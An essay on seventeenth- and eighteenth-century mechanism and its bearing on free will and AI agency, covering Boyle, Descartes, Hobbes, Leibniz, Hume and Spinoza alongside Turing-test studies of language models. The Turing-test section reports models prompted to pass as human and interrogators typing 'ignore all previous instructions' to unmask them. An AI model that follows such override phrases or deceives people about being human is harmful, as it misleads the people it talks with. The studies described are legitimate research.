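# The mechanical picture of mind, free will and the agency of AI systems

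## What is the mechanical picture of nature, and what does it claim?

Mechanism is the view that a thing's parts, and the laws they follow, fully explain its behavior, without appeal to purposes in nature. It took shape in seventeenth-century Europe as a doctrine about stones, planets, air and fire. Its best-known defenders included the French philosopher René Descartes and, in England, Thomas Hobbes and the chemist Robert Boyle. Some mechanists extended the doctrine to the human body, and a few to thought itself, which raised a question that philosophers still debate: if a person is an arrangement of parts obeying laws, in what sense does the person choose anything? People now ask the same question about AI systems, often starting from the same premises, sometimes to argue that a machine cannot choose and sometimes to argue that it could.

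### The physics that mechanism replaced

University teaching before the mechanists came largely from Aristotle. In this tradition, each kind of thing has a form, or nature, that makes it what it is and explains what it does. *Mechanism, in modern philosophy* (MacIntosh, 2016) gives the example of snow, which was white because it was the nature of snow to be white. Ordinary bodies were made of four elements (earth, water, air and fire), and Aristotelians used two pairs of opposites, hot and cold, wet and dry, to explain their other qualities, such as heaviness and density. Each element also had a natural place, and a body moved towards its place as towards a goal. A stone fell because earthy things belonged at the centre of the world. Physics therefore included purposes, which Aristotelians called final causes, and attributed them to stones as well as to animals.

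Boyle complained, in a passage MacIntosh quotes, that explanations of this kind make it very easy to account for nature in general and almost impossible to explain any particular thing in it. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made the same complaint as a joke, writing that his predecessors might as well have held that a pocket watch tells the time by a "faculty of clockness", without needing wheels. His remark is quoted at the start of some teaching notes on Boyle, *On the Excellency and Grounds of the Corpuscular or Mechanical Philosophy*.

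### Matter, motion and a pan of hot water

Boyle wanted to start from a much shorter list of basic properties. He held that all matter is the same stuff and has shape, size and motion, and that bodies made of several particles also have texture, meaning the way the particles fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Boyle* (2002) points out that this reversed the old scheme, because hot, cold, wet and dry now had to be explained instead of being used as explanations. Matter on this view is inert. Boyle's *The Grounds for and Excellence of the Corpuscular or Mechanical Philosophy* (1674) argues that unmoved matter does nothing, and that one piece of matter can act on another only through motion. In practice this meant action by contact, in which one body strikes another and drives it along or breaks it up.

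Boyle used a lock and key to explain the powers that things seem to have. When a smith shapes a key to fit a lock, the key gains the power to open it, yet the smith has added nothing to the iron except a shape.

Boyle's account of heat in *The Origin of Forms and Qualities* (1666) shows how an explanation of this kind works in detail. Boyle held that water feels cold when its particles move less than the fluids in the hand that touches it. Fire makes the particles move faster, and away from the fire they pass their extra motion to the air and the pan until the surplus is gone. He was answering the Aristotelians, who argued that hot water cools by itself because its form brings it back to its natural state. By Boyle's account, they pressed this argument more confidently than any other. He replied that the water is not returning to anything, and added that nobody knew whether it would cool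 at all if it stood somewhere outside the world, with no air or vessel to take the motion away.

Nine years later, in *Experiments, Notes, etc. about the Mechanical Origine or Production*, Boyle said more exactly which motion he meant by heat. The motion must be violent and run in all directions at once, and the moving particles must be too small to perceive singly. A high wind moves fast but all one way, so it is not hot. Sand in a whirlwind moves fast and in every direction, but the grains are too big. A hammer that keeps striking a nail heats the nail's head, though the hammer has no heat to pass on and supplies only motion.

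Boyle also tried to rule out a rival account of cold. Sal ammoniac (ammonium chloride, a salt) chills water as it dissolves, but a sceptic could say that the powder was colder than the water to begin with. So Boyle warmed both before mixing them. Within about half a minute the spirit in his sealed thermometer began to drop, and within a few minutes it stood well below its level in the unwarmed water, even though neither ingredient had been cold when he mixed them.

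The experiment does not show that particles slowed down, and Boyle knew this. He claimed only that mechanical principles would probably prove sufficient to explain the qualities of bodies, and expressly did not claim that they were the only principles that could. He compared this to explaining a clock. We can show that a clock is not alive by describing some arrangement of wheels and springs that would strike the hours, even if the clock has a different one inside.

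That is a modest standard of proof, and it left the mechanists open to criticism. Boyle thought their principles applied to everything, much as a few letters make up all the words in a library, and he mocked people who accepted the laws of mechanics for a town clock but not for a pocket watch. But nobody could see the particles. Des Chene, in the encyclopedia entry *Mechanism*, reports that by the early eighteenth century guesses about their shapes had come to look stale, and that guesses based on analogy alone begged the question as badly as the old forms had. The mechanists also had no convincing account of what holds a solid body together. Descartes said that its parts are at rest relative to one another, which Leibniz thought was no answer. Living things were the hardest to explain mechanically.

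### From pushes to laws

The mechanists disagreed about a good deal. Descartes identified matter with extension, that is, with taking up space, which implies that all space contains matter and there is no vacuum. He thought whirlpools of fine particles carried the planets round the sun, and he excluded the mind from his mechanical account of nature. Hobbes reduced all phenomena to matter in motion and denied that philosophy could know anything of spiritual substances. According to a second entry titled *Mechanism*, he was also more sceptical than Descartes about physics, since he took mechanical accounts to concern the appearances of things and not their true natures. Boyle believed in immaterial souls, preferred experiments to systems, and would not commit himself on whether matter can be divided for ever.

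Descartes and Boyle also disagreed about purposes. Descartes kept them out of physics, while Boyle wrote a treatise defending them. Boyle's view was more typical. *Framing Mechanisms* (2019), a historical study of the word "mechanism", finds that most early mechanists, apart from Descartes and some of his associates, saw the body as a machine that God had built for a purpose. But Boyle denied that matter has purposes of its own, writing that inanimate things "act not by choice, but by a necessary impulse". Mechanism therefore denies that a stone or a wheel has purposes, but a mechanist may still believe that a maker has them.

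Then came gravity. In the *Principia* of 1687 Isaac Newton showed that one law covers both falling bodies and the planets. In modern notation it is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force with which two bodies attract each other, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. No term in the formula stands for contact, or for anything lying between the two bodies. Newton did not claim that the attraction crosses a void, but he named no medium that carries it either, and Des Chene notes that he left open the chance of a mechanical explanation later. Meanwhile he had demolished Descartes's whirlpools.

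Gravity was awkward for anyone who had adopted mechanism for its clarity. Boyle had required that explanations of unseen things use only causes already familiar from things we can see, such as pushes. An attraction across millions of miles, with no account of how it acts, did not meet that requirement well. But the law of gravitation gave the right orbits, so natural philosophers kept it. During the eighteenth century they added electrical, magnetic and chemical properties to those they used in explanations. They still called the enterprise mechanical, but the word had come to mean explanation by laws rather than by pushes.

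The looser sense is the one that matters for arguments about minds, and it claims less than the older one. Seventeenth-century mechanists specified what kind of cause to expect, while mechanists after Newton claim only that there are parts and that they obey laws. Learning anything more, including whether the laws allow for chance, requires examining the laws themselves.

### Four claims that travel together

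Newton's laws encouraged people to treat several different ideas as one: that the parts of a system follow laws, that the system has only one possible future, that this future can be calculated, and that it can be forecast. The second *Mechanism* entry even lists a denial of chance among the things that mechanism generally entails. All four ideas hold for the planets. Given their positions and velocities today, the equations yield one set of positions for next year, and an astronomer can work them out in advance. But the planets are an unusually easy case, and in other systems some of these ideas hold without the others.

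Mechanism is the claim that a thing's parts and their laws explain what it does, without purposes in nature. The laws can be of any kind. If the basic laws give only probabilities, a thing can be entirely mechanical and still have more than one possible future.

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. It does not require that the world consist of inert matter. Leibniz, for example, believed that God had arranged every motion in advance, but also that bodies contain immaterial centres of activity, called monads, which Descartes's physics excludes.

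Something is computable if a Turing machine could work it out step by step. A Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is a model of a calculator that reads and writes symbols by following a finite table of rules. Determinism does not guarantee computability, because the laws of nature might allow only one future even if no step-by-step procedure could work out what it is.

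An event is predictable to someone if they can know its outcome beforehand with the measurements and time they have. An outcome can be computable yet unpredictable to everyone, for instance if the calculation takes longer than the event. Prediction can also succeed without determinism. A life insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year whether or not anything fixes the date of each death.

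### What free will is supposed to be

Free will is the capacity to choose between courses of action and to control which of them one takes. Almost everything else about it is in dispute. Some philosophers think a choice is free only if the person could have chosen differently given exactly the same past and laws of nature. Others think a choice is free if it comes from the person's own reasons and nobody compelled it.

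The main positions follow from asking whether free will and determinism can both be real. Compatibilists hold that they can: free will can exist even if determinism is true. This commits them to no view about whether determinism is in fact true. Incompatibilists hold that free will cannot exist if determinism is true, which by itself leaves open whether anyone is free. An incompatibilist who thinks that people do have free will must conclude that determinism is false, and philosophers call this view libertarianism. (It has no connection with the political view of the same name.)

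Free-will sceptics hold that nobody has the kind of free will that blame and desert would require. The obvious argument for scepticism starts from determinism, but sceptics can also argue from chance. If a choice came about partly by chance, it is hard to see how the person would control the chance part any more than they would control a determined choice. The sceptics' position therefore doesn't depend much on whether determinism is true.

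### The argument from mechanism to machines

Put in a row, these ideas make an argument that starts with the brain and ends with AI:

1. The brain works by mechanical law.
2. So a step-by-step procedure could fully compute a person's thought.
3. So the past fixes each choice before the person makes it.
4. So nobody has free will.
5. An AI system is openly a computation, so it has no free will either.

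This argument is a composite. Different people have held different parts of it, and no single author's text contains all five steps in this form. Each "so" also depends on a further assumption. Getting from step 1 to step 2 requires that the brain's laws are computable and that thought is nothing more than what the brain does. Step 3 requires that the computation involves no chance, but a program can include random draws. Step 3 would also follow from determinism alone, without any mention of computing. Step 4 follows only for incompatibilists. Step 5 assumes that whatever computation rules out for people, it also rules out for machines.

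Some people accept that humans are mechanisms but draw the opposite conclusion about free will. They reason that we are mechanisms and we choose freely, so being a mechanism does not rule out free will. It follows only that a machine could have free will, not that every machine does. A thermostat is a mechanism too, and nobody thinks it chooses the temperature. Both this argument and the one against free will assume that people are mechanisms. Descartes, who did as much as anyone to promote the view of the human body as a machine, rejected that view of the mind.

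## How did thinking come to be described as a mechanical process?

Philosophers had a detailed mechanical account of the body before they had one of thought. In Part V of his *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes imagined that God had made a human body out of ordinary matter and put no soul into it, and he argued that this body could do nearly everything an animal does. Heat in the heart would make each drop of blood expand suddenly as it entered, opening some valves and shutting others, and the heartbeat would follow from this as necessarily as a clock's movement follows from its weights and wheels. (In fact, the heart is a muscle and pumps by contracting.) The finest and liveliest parts of the blood, the "animal spirits", would rise to the brain and flow through the nerves to move the muscles. The body would also sleep and wake, store impressions in a memory, and move in ways that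 suited its hunger or the objects around it.

Descartes's evidence that no soul was needed for all this was fairly indirect. A severed head keeps moving and biting the earth for a while after the animal has died. Craftsmen could build automata that made many different movements with only a few parts, and an animal has a great many bones, nerves and muscles. He concluded that animals are machines and have no reason at all. He wrote that if someone built a machine with the organs and outward shape of an ape, we could never tell it from a real one.

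### Descartes's two tests

Two tests, however, would expose a machine in the shape of a person. The first is conversation. Descartes granted that a machine might speak, for example by asking what you want when you touch it in one place and crying out that you are hurting it when you touch it in another. But it could never arrange its words to suit whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. In Massey's translation, printed in *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*, the machine would have to respond to the meaning of everything that might be said in its presence to pass.

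The second test is action. A machine might do some things better than we do, but it would fail at others, and its failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its organs, not from knowledge.

Descartes supported both tests with one argument. He held that reason is a universal instrument that works in every kind of situation, while a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each action, and that life presents far too many situations for a machine to contain an arrangement for every one. He called such a machine "morally impossible", which then meant so unlikely that no sensible person would count on it, not that the idea contradicts itself.

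The weak point is the premise that each action needs its own piece of machinery. That was roughly true of the automata Descartes knew, in which a figure that turned its head had a lever for doing so, but it is false of a programmable computer, which can perform different actions with the same circuits by following different instructions.

Descartes used the same tests on animals. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words but never show that they understand them, while people born deaf and mute cannot speak but still invent signs. He concluded that the difference cannot lie in the organs of speech. He also did not count an animal's special skill as a sign of mind, since a clock keeps better time than we do. If skill at one task proved reason, he argued, animals would have more reason than people and would beat us at everything. This last inference is poor, because plenty of people are excellent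 at one thing and hopeless at another, and nobody concludes that they have no reason.

### Hobbes: reasoning as adding names

Hobbes denied that there was an immaterial mind, so he needed another explanation for everything Descartes had assigned to it. He began with the senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes*, he thought that an object presses on a sense organ and the motion travels inwards to the brain and heart. These push back, and we experience the outward push as a thing outside us. The entry objects that things arriving from outside move inwards, so it is unclear why an outward push should make a sensation seem to come from outside. Hobbes also thought that the motion fades gradually after the object has gone, and that what remains of it is imagination or memory.

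Like people, dogs have senses and memories, and Hobbes allowed that a dog can learn to understand its master's call. But he thought people can reason because they also have language. In *Of Reason, and Science*, the fifth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he defined reason as "nothing but Reckoning", meaning the adding and subtracting of the consequences of general names. In his account, geometers add lines and angles, lawyers add laws to facts to find out who did wrong, and political writers add up agreements to find people's duties. He compared someone who takes conclusions on trust from books to the head of a household who totals the bills without checking how anyone arrived at them.

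Hobbes gave worked examples in *De Corpore* (1655). Adding the ideas of four-sided, equal-sided and right-angled gives the idea of a square. A statement adds two names, so "snow" and "white" give "snow is white". A syllogism, which draws a conclusion from two premises that share a term, adds three names:

- Every man is an animal (man + animal).
- Every animal is a body (animal + body).
- Therefore every man is a body (man + body).

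The shared term, "animal", connects the premises and does not appear in the conclusion. But Hobbes also considered an argument that keeps the first premise, adds that some animals have four feet, and concludes that some men do too. The terms are added in the same way, but the conclusion is false. Hobbes knew that the argument was defective, but the idea of adding does not explain why. It fails because of the difference between "every" and "some", which logicians had understood long before anyone described reasoning as addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore doubts that the language of addition contributed much.

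Hobbes also did not describe how the motions he wrote about in the brain could carry out his sums of names.

### Leibniz's numbers, wheels and mill

In 1666, at about twenty, Leibniz wrote that Hobbes was right to say that everything our mind does is a computation, and he compared "is" and "is not" to plus and minus. He then spent years working on exact rules for these computations and a machine that could do them, neither of which Hobbes had supplied.

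In papers of 1679, Leibniz assigned numbers to concepts and multiplied them to make more complex concepts. If animal is 2 and rational is 3, then man, the rational animal, is 6. "Every man is an animal" is true because 6 is divisible by 2. Hobbes's first syllogism works by this method. Now let body be 2, sentient 3 and rational 5. An animal is a sentient body, so its number is 2 × 3 = 6, and the number for man is 6 × 5 = 30. Since 30 is divisible by 6, and 6 by 2, 30 must be divisible by 2, so every man is a body. The quadruped argument is invalid, and it fails by this method too, because "some animals are quadrupeds" does not make 6 divisible by the number for quadruped, so nothing follows about 30.

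A clerk could check such an argument by doing the division, without knowing what any of the words meant. Leibniz hoped to extend the method until two philosophers who disagreed could pick up their pens, like accountants, and say "let us calculate". He never came close. Negative statements were hard to handle, so he had to give each term a pair of numbers instead of one. A bigger problem is that somebody must first break every concept down correctly into its simple parts, and philosophers disagree about that more than about the logic.

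Leibniz had more success with his calculator, and showed an unfinished model to the Royal Society in London in 1673. The design used drums with nine teeth of different lengths. The operator set a digit by sliding a small gear along a drum, so that one turn of the drum moved the gear by that many teeth and added the digit. To multiply, the operator repeated the turn. The mechanism for carrying tens was unreliable, but the machine showed how wheels could do arithmetic, whereas Hobbes had not shown how the brain could.

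Despite this work, Leibniz concluded that the mind is not a machine. In section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714), he imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another, but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz inferred that perception must belong to a simple substance, something without parts, and not to a machine.

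One possible reply to Leibniz's mill argument draws on his own calculator. A visitor walking through an enlarged version would see drums and gears but no addition, even though the machine adds. Someone who knew which wheel positions stood for which digits could work out from the gears why the totals were right. The visitor to the mill may also lack only the right description of what the parts are doing.

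Leibniz could answer that addition differs from perception. Addition is a matter of which wheel positions follow which, so a full description of the wheels explains it, but a full description of the mill's wheels would still leave us asking why there is any perception. He also defined perception as a single state that represents many things at once, and held that only something without parts could be in such a state. A reader who rejects this premise can agree about everything the visitor sees and still think that the whole machine perceives. The mill is a good challenge to anyone who claims to have explained perception mechanically, but it does not prove that nobody ever will. One can also agree with Leibniz about perception and still think that wheels could carry out every step of an argument.

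### Medicine and the case for thinking matter

Julien Offray de La Mettrie, a French army doctor, drew on evidence from patients and animals. In *Man a Machine*, which he published anonymously in Leiden in 1747, he agreed with Descartes that animals are machines and argued that people are too. He suggested that Descartes had separated mind from matter as a trick to get his physiology past the theologians.

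Much of La Mettrie's evidence was about how the body affects the mind. Fever, opium, wine, coffee and a good meal all change how a person thinks and feels. He also collected cases of flesh that moves by itself. A muscle cut out of an animal contracts when pricked, a frog's heart keeps beating outside its body, and the pieces of a chopped-up polyp grow into whole polyps. These cases counted against the older view that matter is inert and needs something else to move it.

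La Mettrie also disagreed with Descartes about speech. He thought a patient teacher might get an ape to talk, using methods developed for deaf pupils. He thought a talking machine was possible too, now that the inventor Jacques de Vaucanson had built a mechanical flute player and a mechanical duck. He was probably wrong about apes. Chomsky (2017), in *The Galilean Challenge*, reports that even arduous training does not give them the most elementary properties of language. His guess about talking machines was better, though it took more than two centuries to build one.

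La Mettrie gave many examples but said little about how the brain produces a thought. The English physician David Hartley proposed a mechanism in *Observations on Man* (1749). He adopted Newton's suggestion that sensations travel along the nerves as vibrations of tiny particles. Repeated vibrations, he thought, leave the brain disposed to vibrate faintly in the same way, and these faint vibrations correspond to ideas. If two vibrations occur together often enough, either one will set off the faint version of the other. He used this to explain trains of thought and habit. For example, someone learning the harpsichord attends to each finger movement at first, but can eventually play while thinking about something else.

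Hartley had only indirect evidence for the vibrations themselves. If someone whirls a glowing coal in the dark, we see a ring of light, so the effect on the eye must outlast the light that caused it, as a vibration would. But many other processes would outlast it too, and nobody had seen a nerve vibrate. The associations were much easier to observe. Hartley also explicitly denied that he was giving matter the power to sense anything, and claimed only that vibrations and sensations go together.

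Joseph Priestley, the chemist and Dissenting minister, published a shortened edition of Hartley in 1775 that left out most of the vibrations. In *Disquisitions Relating to Matter and Spirit* (1777), he argued that matter thinks. To the old objection that matter cannot think because it is solid and inert, he replied that physics no longer described matter that way. He held that solidity is a force of repulsion, that bodies attract one another at a distance, and that we know nothing of matter beyond such powers. If matter can attract, he reasoned, we cannot rule out in advance that it can think. He added that we never find thought without a living brain, that mental powers grow and decline with the body, and that we should not assume more causes than we need.

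The medical evidence shows that thinking depends on the body, but believers in the soul could accept that, however many examples were added. Descartes himself wrote that the soul does not merely sit in the body like a pilot in a ship, but forms a much closer union with it. Damage to the body could impair thinking even if the soul does the thinking, just as a violinist plays badly on a broken violin. Priestley's point about needless causes is stronger, because to answer it, believers in the soul must name something that the brain could not do by itself, as Descartes had done with conversation.

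### Machines in conversation

Turing's 1950 imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, is close enough to Descartes's first test to serve as a trial of it. In the usual version, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that both Descartes and Turing treated conversation as important evidence of thought. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, cites evidence that Descartes's test influenced Turing's.

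Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game with language models, which are trained neural networks that assign probabilities to the next piece of text and use them to generate text. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each interrogator chatted for up to five minutes on a split screen with another participant and an AI system, then chose which one was human. Some models received only a minimal prompt, which described the game and told them to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were not just guessing.

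After 1,023 of these games, they ran 396 more with new participants, and each game lasted fifteen minutes. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired, with GPT-5. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator mistook the machine for the human.

| System | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
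| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 21% | not tested |

A score of 50% means that interrogators could not tell the machine from the person, and Jones and Bergen count this as a pass. (*Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's often-quoted figures of five minutes and 70% were part of a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not a pass mark.) Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real person in nearly three-quarters of games, so it did better than the pass mark. Guessing cannot explain this result, because the same interrogators usually spotted ELIZA.

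A Finnish experiment offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which is scarcer than English in training data and differs considerably between its written and spoken forms. In May 2026 they asked 36 judges to tell ChatGPT 5.2 from a person. At the end, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human 23 times and were right twice. But 36 verdicts are too few to rule out a moderate ability to spot the machine, and the researchers had also told the model how long the human's answer was.

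Machines do much worse in speech than in writing. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), the best system in English passed as human 37.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% for real speakers. But Descartes's test allows "words or other signs", so a machine can meet it in writing.

### What a pass refutes

Turing's test is in one respect harder than Descartes's. A machine can give apt replies, as Descartes asked, and still fail Turing's test because an interrogator recognises its style or notices that it knows too much. GPT-4.5 failed the Turing test without its persona, but that doesn't show that its replies weren't apt. In Jones and Bergen's games, some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who picked the human because the human *didn't* know something.

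In another respect the test was easier than Descartes's, which required a reply to anything anyone might say. Fifteen minutes of chat, mostly about daily life, covers only a small part of that. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. These tactics were rare, and the people who tried them may just have been better interrogators.

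Even so, Descartes's claim about conversation has turned out to be wrong. He said that no mechanism could vary its words to suit what people say to it. Language models do this in ordinary use, and a single trained network computes all their replies, with no separate part for each one. Descartes also set the standard at what the dullest person can do, so it is hard to defend his claim by pointing to the models' occasional blunders.

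This damages his argument for the soul. He reasoned that people converse, that no machine could, and that people must therefore have something no machine has. The second premise is now false, so conversation is no longer evidence for an immaterial mind in people. But this does not show that people have no such mind, that a brain works like a language model, or that the models understand anything. Leibniz's question about perception applies to them too.

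Descartes's second test, however, concerns "all the occurrences of life", and a text conversation covers very little of that. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier experiment with rock climbers in which a model handled the slang and the facts well but could not talk convincingly about fear or training. They expect models to have "jagged" abilities, strong in one area and weak in another. This resembles Descartes's example of a clock that keeps better time than we do. But uneven ability shows at most that a machine works differently from us, and people's abilities are uneven too.

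### Speech that the situation does not cause

The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks Descartes noticed that people's remarks suit the situation without being caused by it, and that a Turing test does not measure this. In Chomsky's terms, a machine is impelled to act in a certain way, while a person may only be inclined to.

Carchidi divides Chomsky's idea into three features that must occur together. First, human speech is free of stimulus control. A person who sees a red chair may say "red", or "chair", or something about a grandmother's kitchen, and the chair does not determine which. Second, speech is unbounded, because there is no limit to the new sentences a speaker can form. Third, it is appropriate, meaning that listeners find it coherent and might have said something similar themselves.

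Carchidi argues that language models lack the first feature. A model that receives text produces a likely continuation, and it stays silent or starts a conversation only if someone has set it up to do so. Drawing words at random makes the output less predictable, but in his view it does not free the model from its input. In a Turing test, the machine cannot even choose whether to take part. He concludes that a machine could pass Turing's test and still fail Descartes's.

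This is a fair description of a chatbot, but it is less clear that people are as different as the argument needs. We can tell from a transcript that replies are varied and apt, but not whether anything caused them, even when a human wrote them. Chomsky argued in 1959, against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, that we cannot identify the stimulus for a remark until we have heard the remark. That is a strong objection to explaining speech by outside stimuli alone, but memories, moods and plans could still cause what a person says. Carchidi denies that internal bodily states do any better as causes, because nobody can list the states that go with particular utterances. That is weak evidence that speech has no internal causes. Chomsky himself claims less. He writes that linguists have made considerable progress in describing the system of language in a speaker's head, but that its free creative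 use "remains a mystery".

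## Did the first mechanists about the mind leave room for free will?

Most of the philosophers who described thinking as a mechanical process still believed that people act freely. Descartes could do so easily because he placed the will in the soul, where the laws of matter did not apply. Hobbes could not appeal to such a soul, so in an argument with a bishop he set out a kind of freedom that a moving body could have.

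### Hobbes and Bramhall

In 1645 Hobbes and John Bramhall, the Anglican Bishop of Derry, both royalist exiles from the English Civil War, debated free will at the Marquess of Newcastle's house in Paris. They afterwards sent him their views in writing. According to Gonville & Caius College's *Philosophy in exile*, a Frenchman who knew no English gave his copy of Hobbes's text to a friend to translate, and the friend printed it in 1654 without permission. Bramhall published his side in 1655, and in 1656 Hobbes reprinted the whole exchange with further replies. Hobbes's first answer, *Of Liberty and Necessity*, is in volume 4 of *The English Works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury*, and the 1656 book is in volume 5.

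Hobbes thought that people deliberate much as a horse does when it backs away from a strange shape and then comes forward to avoid the spur. In his view, the desire to do something alternates with the desire to avoid it, and the will is just the last desire before the action. These desires come from the senses and from memories of past rewards and punishments, so outside causes determine what a person wills.

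Hobbes defined liberty as the absence of obstacles outside a thing's own nature, and none of this takes that away. Water is free to run down a channel but not across it, because the banks are in the way. A man in ropes lacks the liberty to walk, but a lame man lacks the power, because the obstacle is in his own body. A person is free to do something if he can do it or refrain from it as he wants. "I acknowledge this liberty, that I can do if I will," Hobbes wrote, but he thought it absurd to add that I can will if I will.

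Hobbes also claimed to prove that every event is necessary. He defined a sufficient cause as one that lacks nothing needed to produce its effect. If the effect could still fail to happen, he argued, something needed must have been missing, so a sufficient cause always produces its effect. Whatever happens must have had a sufficient cause, or it would not have happened. He gave the example of throwing two ones with a pair of dice. Given the dice, the table, the position of the hand and the force of the throw, he said, no other result was possible. Bramhall agreed, but said that the thrower could have thrown harder, or later, or not at all. Hobbes answered that some other throw would then have been necessary.

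Hobbes's proof depends on his definition of a sufficient cause. Suppose that a process has everything it needs to produce either of two results, and nothing settles which one it produces. Hobbes would not call the causes of its result sufficient, but he has not shown that no such process exists.

Bramhall wanted a will with power over itself. Without that power, he wrote, the agent is no freer than "a staff in a man's hand", and bees, spiders and rivers also have Hobbes's kind of liberty. He also objected that nobody blames fire for burning down a city, and the law doesn't punish a thorn for pricking. Threats would be useless against people whose actions are necessary, just as the sight of a rod cannot draw away a dog chained to a post. Advice would be useless too, just as there is no reason to call a council of smiths to discuss how the smaller wheels of a clock should move if the great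 wheel moves them all without fail.

Hobbes had a good answer about advice. He said that deliberation is one of the causes that make a person choose one thing and not another, so the choice would not happen without it. To think otherwise is like reasoning that if I am going to live till tomorrow, I will do so even if I run myself through with a sword today. The same reply works against Bramhall's examples of the clock and the dog. The smiths are outside the clock, but deliberation is part of the mechanism that produces a person's choice. The chain holds the dog whatever it wants, whereas a threat changes what a person wants.

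Hobbes was much less convincing about blame. When asked why we blame people whose wills are not in their own power, he replied, "because they please us not". He thought that to blame something is only to call it bad, as we may call a horse lame though it could not help becoming so. He held that punishment should reform the offender or deter others, and that a judge need not consider what caused the offender's will, because fear of punishment can affect only what people do willingly.

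Hobbes's account explains why punishment is useful, but Bramhall had also asked whether it is just. He said that a good purpose cannot justify punishing someone who is not at fault, just as curing leprosy cannot justify killing infants to bathe in their blood. Hobbes would spare the infants because they have done no harm, but his account leaves no room for the idea that a thief deserves his punishment. Bramhall also pointed out that a child under seven may willingly stab another child, yet this is not legally murder. Hobbes's definition of liberty cannot explain why the law treats the child differently from an adult, because by that definition both are equally free.

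Russell, in *The Free Will Problem*, argues that critics have misread Hobbes here, because he never meant liberty to distinguish moral agents from everything else. In *Leviathan*, people become subject to law by consenting to a sovereign's authority, which animals and small children cannot do. This explains why the child is not subject to law, but it is a weaker answer to the thief, who can say that his consent was as necessitated as his theft and ask why either should count against him.

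Bramhall, for his part, never explained how a will moves itself. He said that the understanding determines the will "morally", by showing it reasons, not "naturally", as one body moves another. Hobbes replied that he did not know what this meant. Russell finds the same distinction later in Samuel Clarke, Thomas Reid and Immanuel Kant.

### Hume: blame needs causes

David Hume, the Scottish philosopher, defined liberty much as Hobbes had. In section 8 of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he described it as a power of acting or not acting according to what the will determines, and said that everyone who is not a prisoner in chains has it. But Hume meant less by necessity than Hobbes did. He argued that when we call one event the necessary effect of another, we have observed only that events of the first kind regularly follow events of the second, and that we have come to expect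 this.

Hume thought that human actions are necessary in this sense, and that everyone relies on their necessity. A prisoner planning his escape studies the gaoler's character as well as the walls, and may decide that the walls would be easier to get through than the gaoler would be to persuade. Someone who leaves a purse of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon might as well expect it to fly away like a feather as to find it there an hour later. On Hume's account, the gaoler stays at his post because of his own character, and necessity does not force him or anyone else to act.

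Hume then reversed Bramhall's objection. Actions are over in a moment, he said, and we can hold one against a person only if it came from something lasting in them, such as malice or greed. If an action had no cause in the person's character, we could learn nothing about them from it, and they would be as innocent after a murder as on the day they were born. He noted that we blame people less for hasty actions than for planned ones, and that we forgive people whose repentance shows a change of character.

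This is a strong argument against anyone who thinks that a free action has no cause, but it does not show that responsibility needs determinism. If greed made a theft very likely but not certain, we could still learn something about the thief from the theft. Believers in a self-moving will could also reply that the person causes the action.

Hume saw that an opponent would ask what caused a person's character. If the chain of causes ends with God, God seems to be responsible for every crime. Hume replied that blame is a natural feeling and that remote speculation doesn't remove it, just as a man with gout gets little comfort from hearing that his pain follows from excellent general laws. Hume may well be right that the feeling persists, but the opponent wanted to know whether it is fair. Hume said that philosophy could not explain God's part in sin.

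### Spinoza's stone

The Dutch philosopher Benedict de Spinoza thought that people believe in free will mostly because they do not know what moves them. In Letter 58, sent to Georg Hermann Schuller in late 1674, he imagined a thrown stone that becomes able to think in flight and notices that it is trying as hard as it can to keep moving. The stone would know of its effort but not of the throw, so it would believe that it was completely free and kept going because it wanted to. Spinoza wrote that human freedom is the same, since people are conscious of their desires but ignorant of the causes. A baby thinks it freely wants milk, and a drunk man thinks he freely says things he later wishes he had not said.

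Hobbes had used a similar example in 1656. If a wooden top whipped by boys could feel its own motion but not the whip, he argued, it would think it moved by its own will.

Spinoza was answering a friend of Schuller's, the mathematician Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, who had said that he could not deny his power to write or not to write without contradicting his own consciousness. The stone is a good reply because if a being with no freedom could feel just as free, the feeling is poor evidence of freedom. But the stone's thoughts came after the throw and have no effect on its path, while a person's thoughts may change what the person does. Spinoza said that what is true of the stone is true of any individual, however complicated. This holds if the point is only that everything has outside causes, but it doesn't follow that our thoughts have no effect on what we do.

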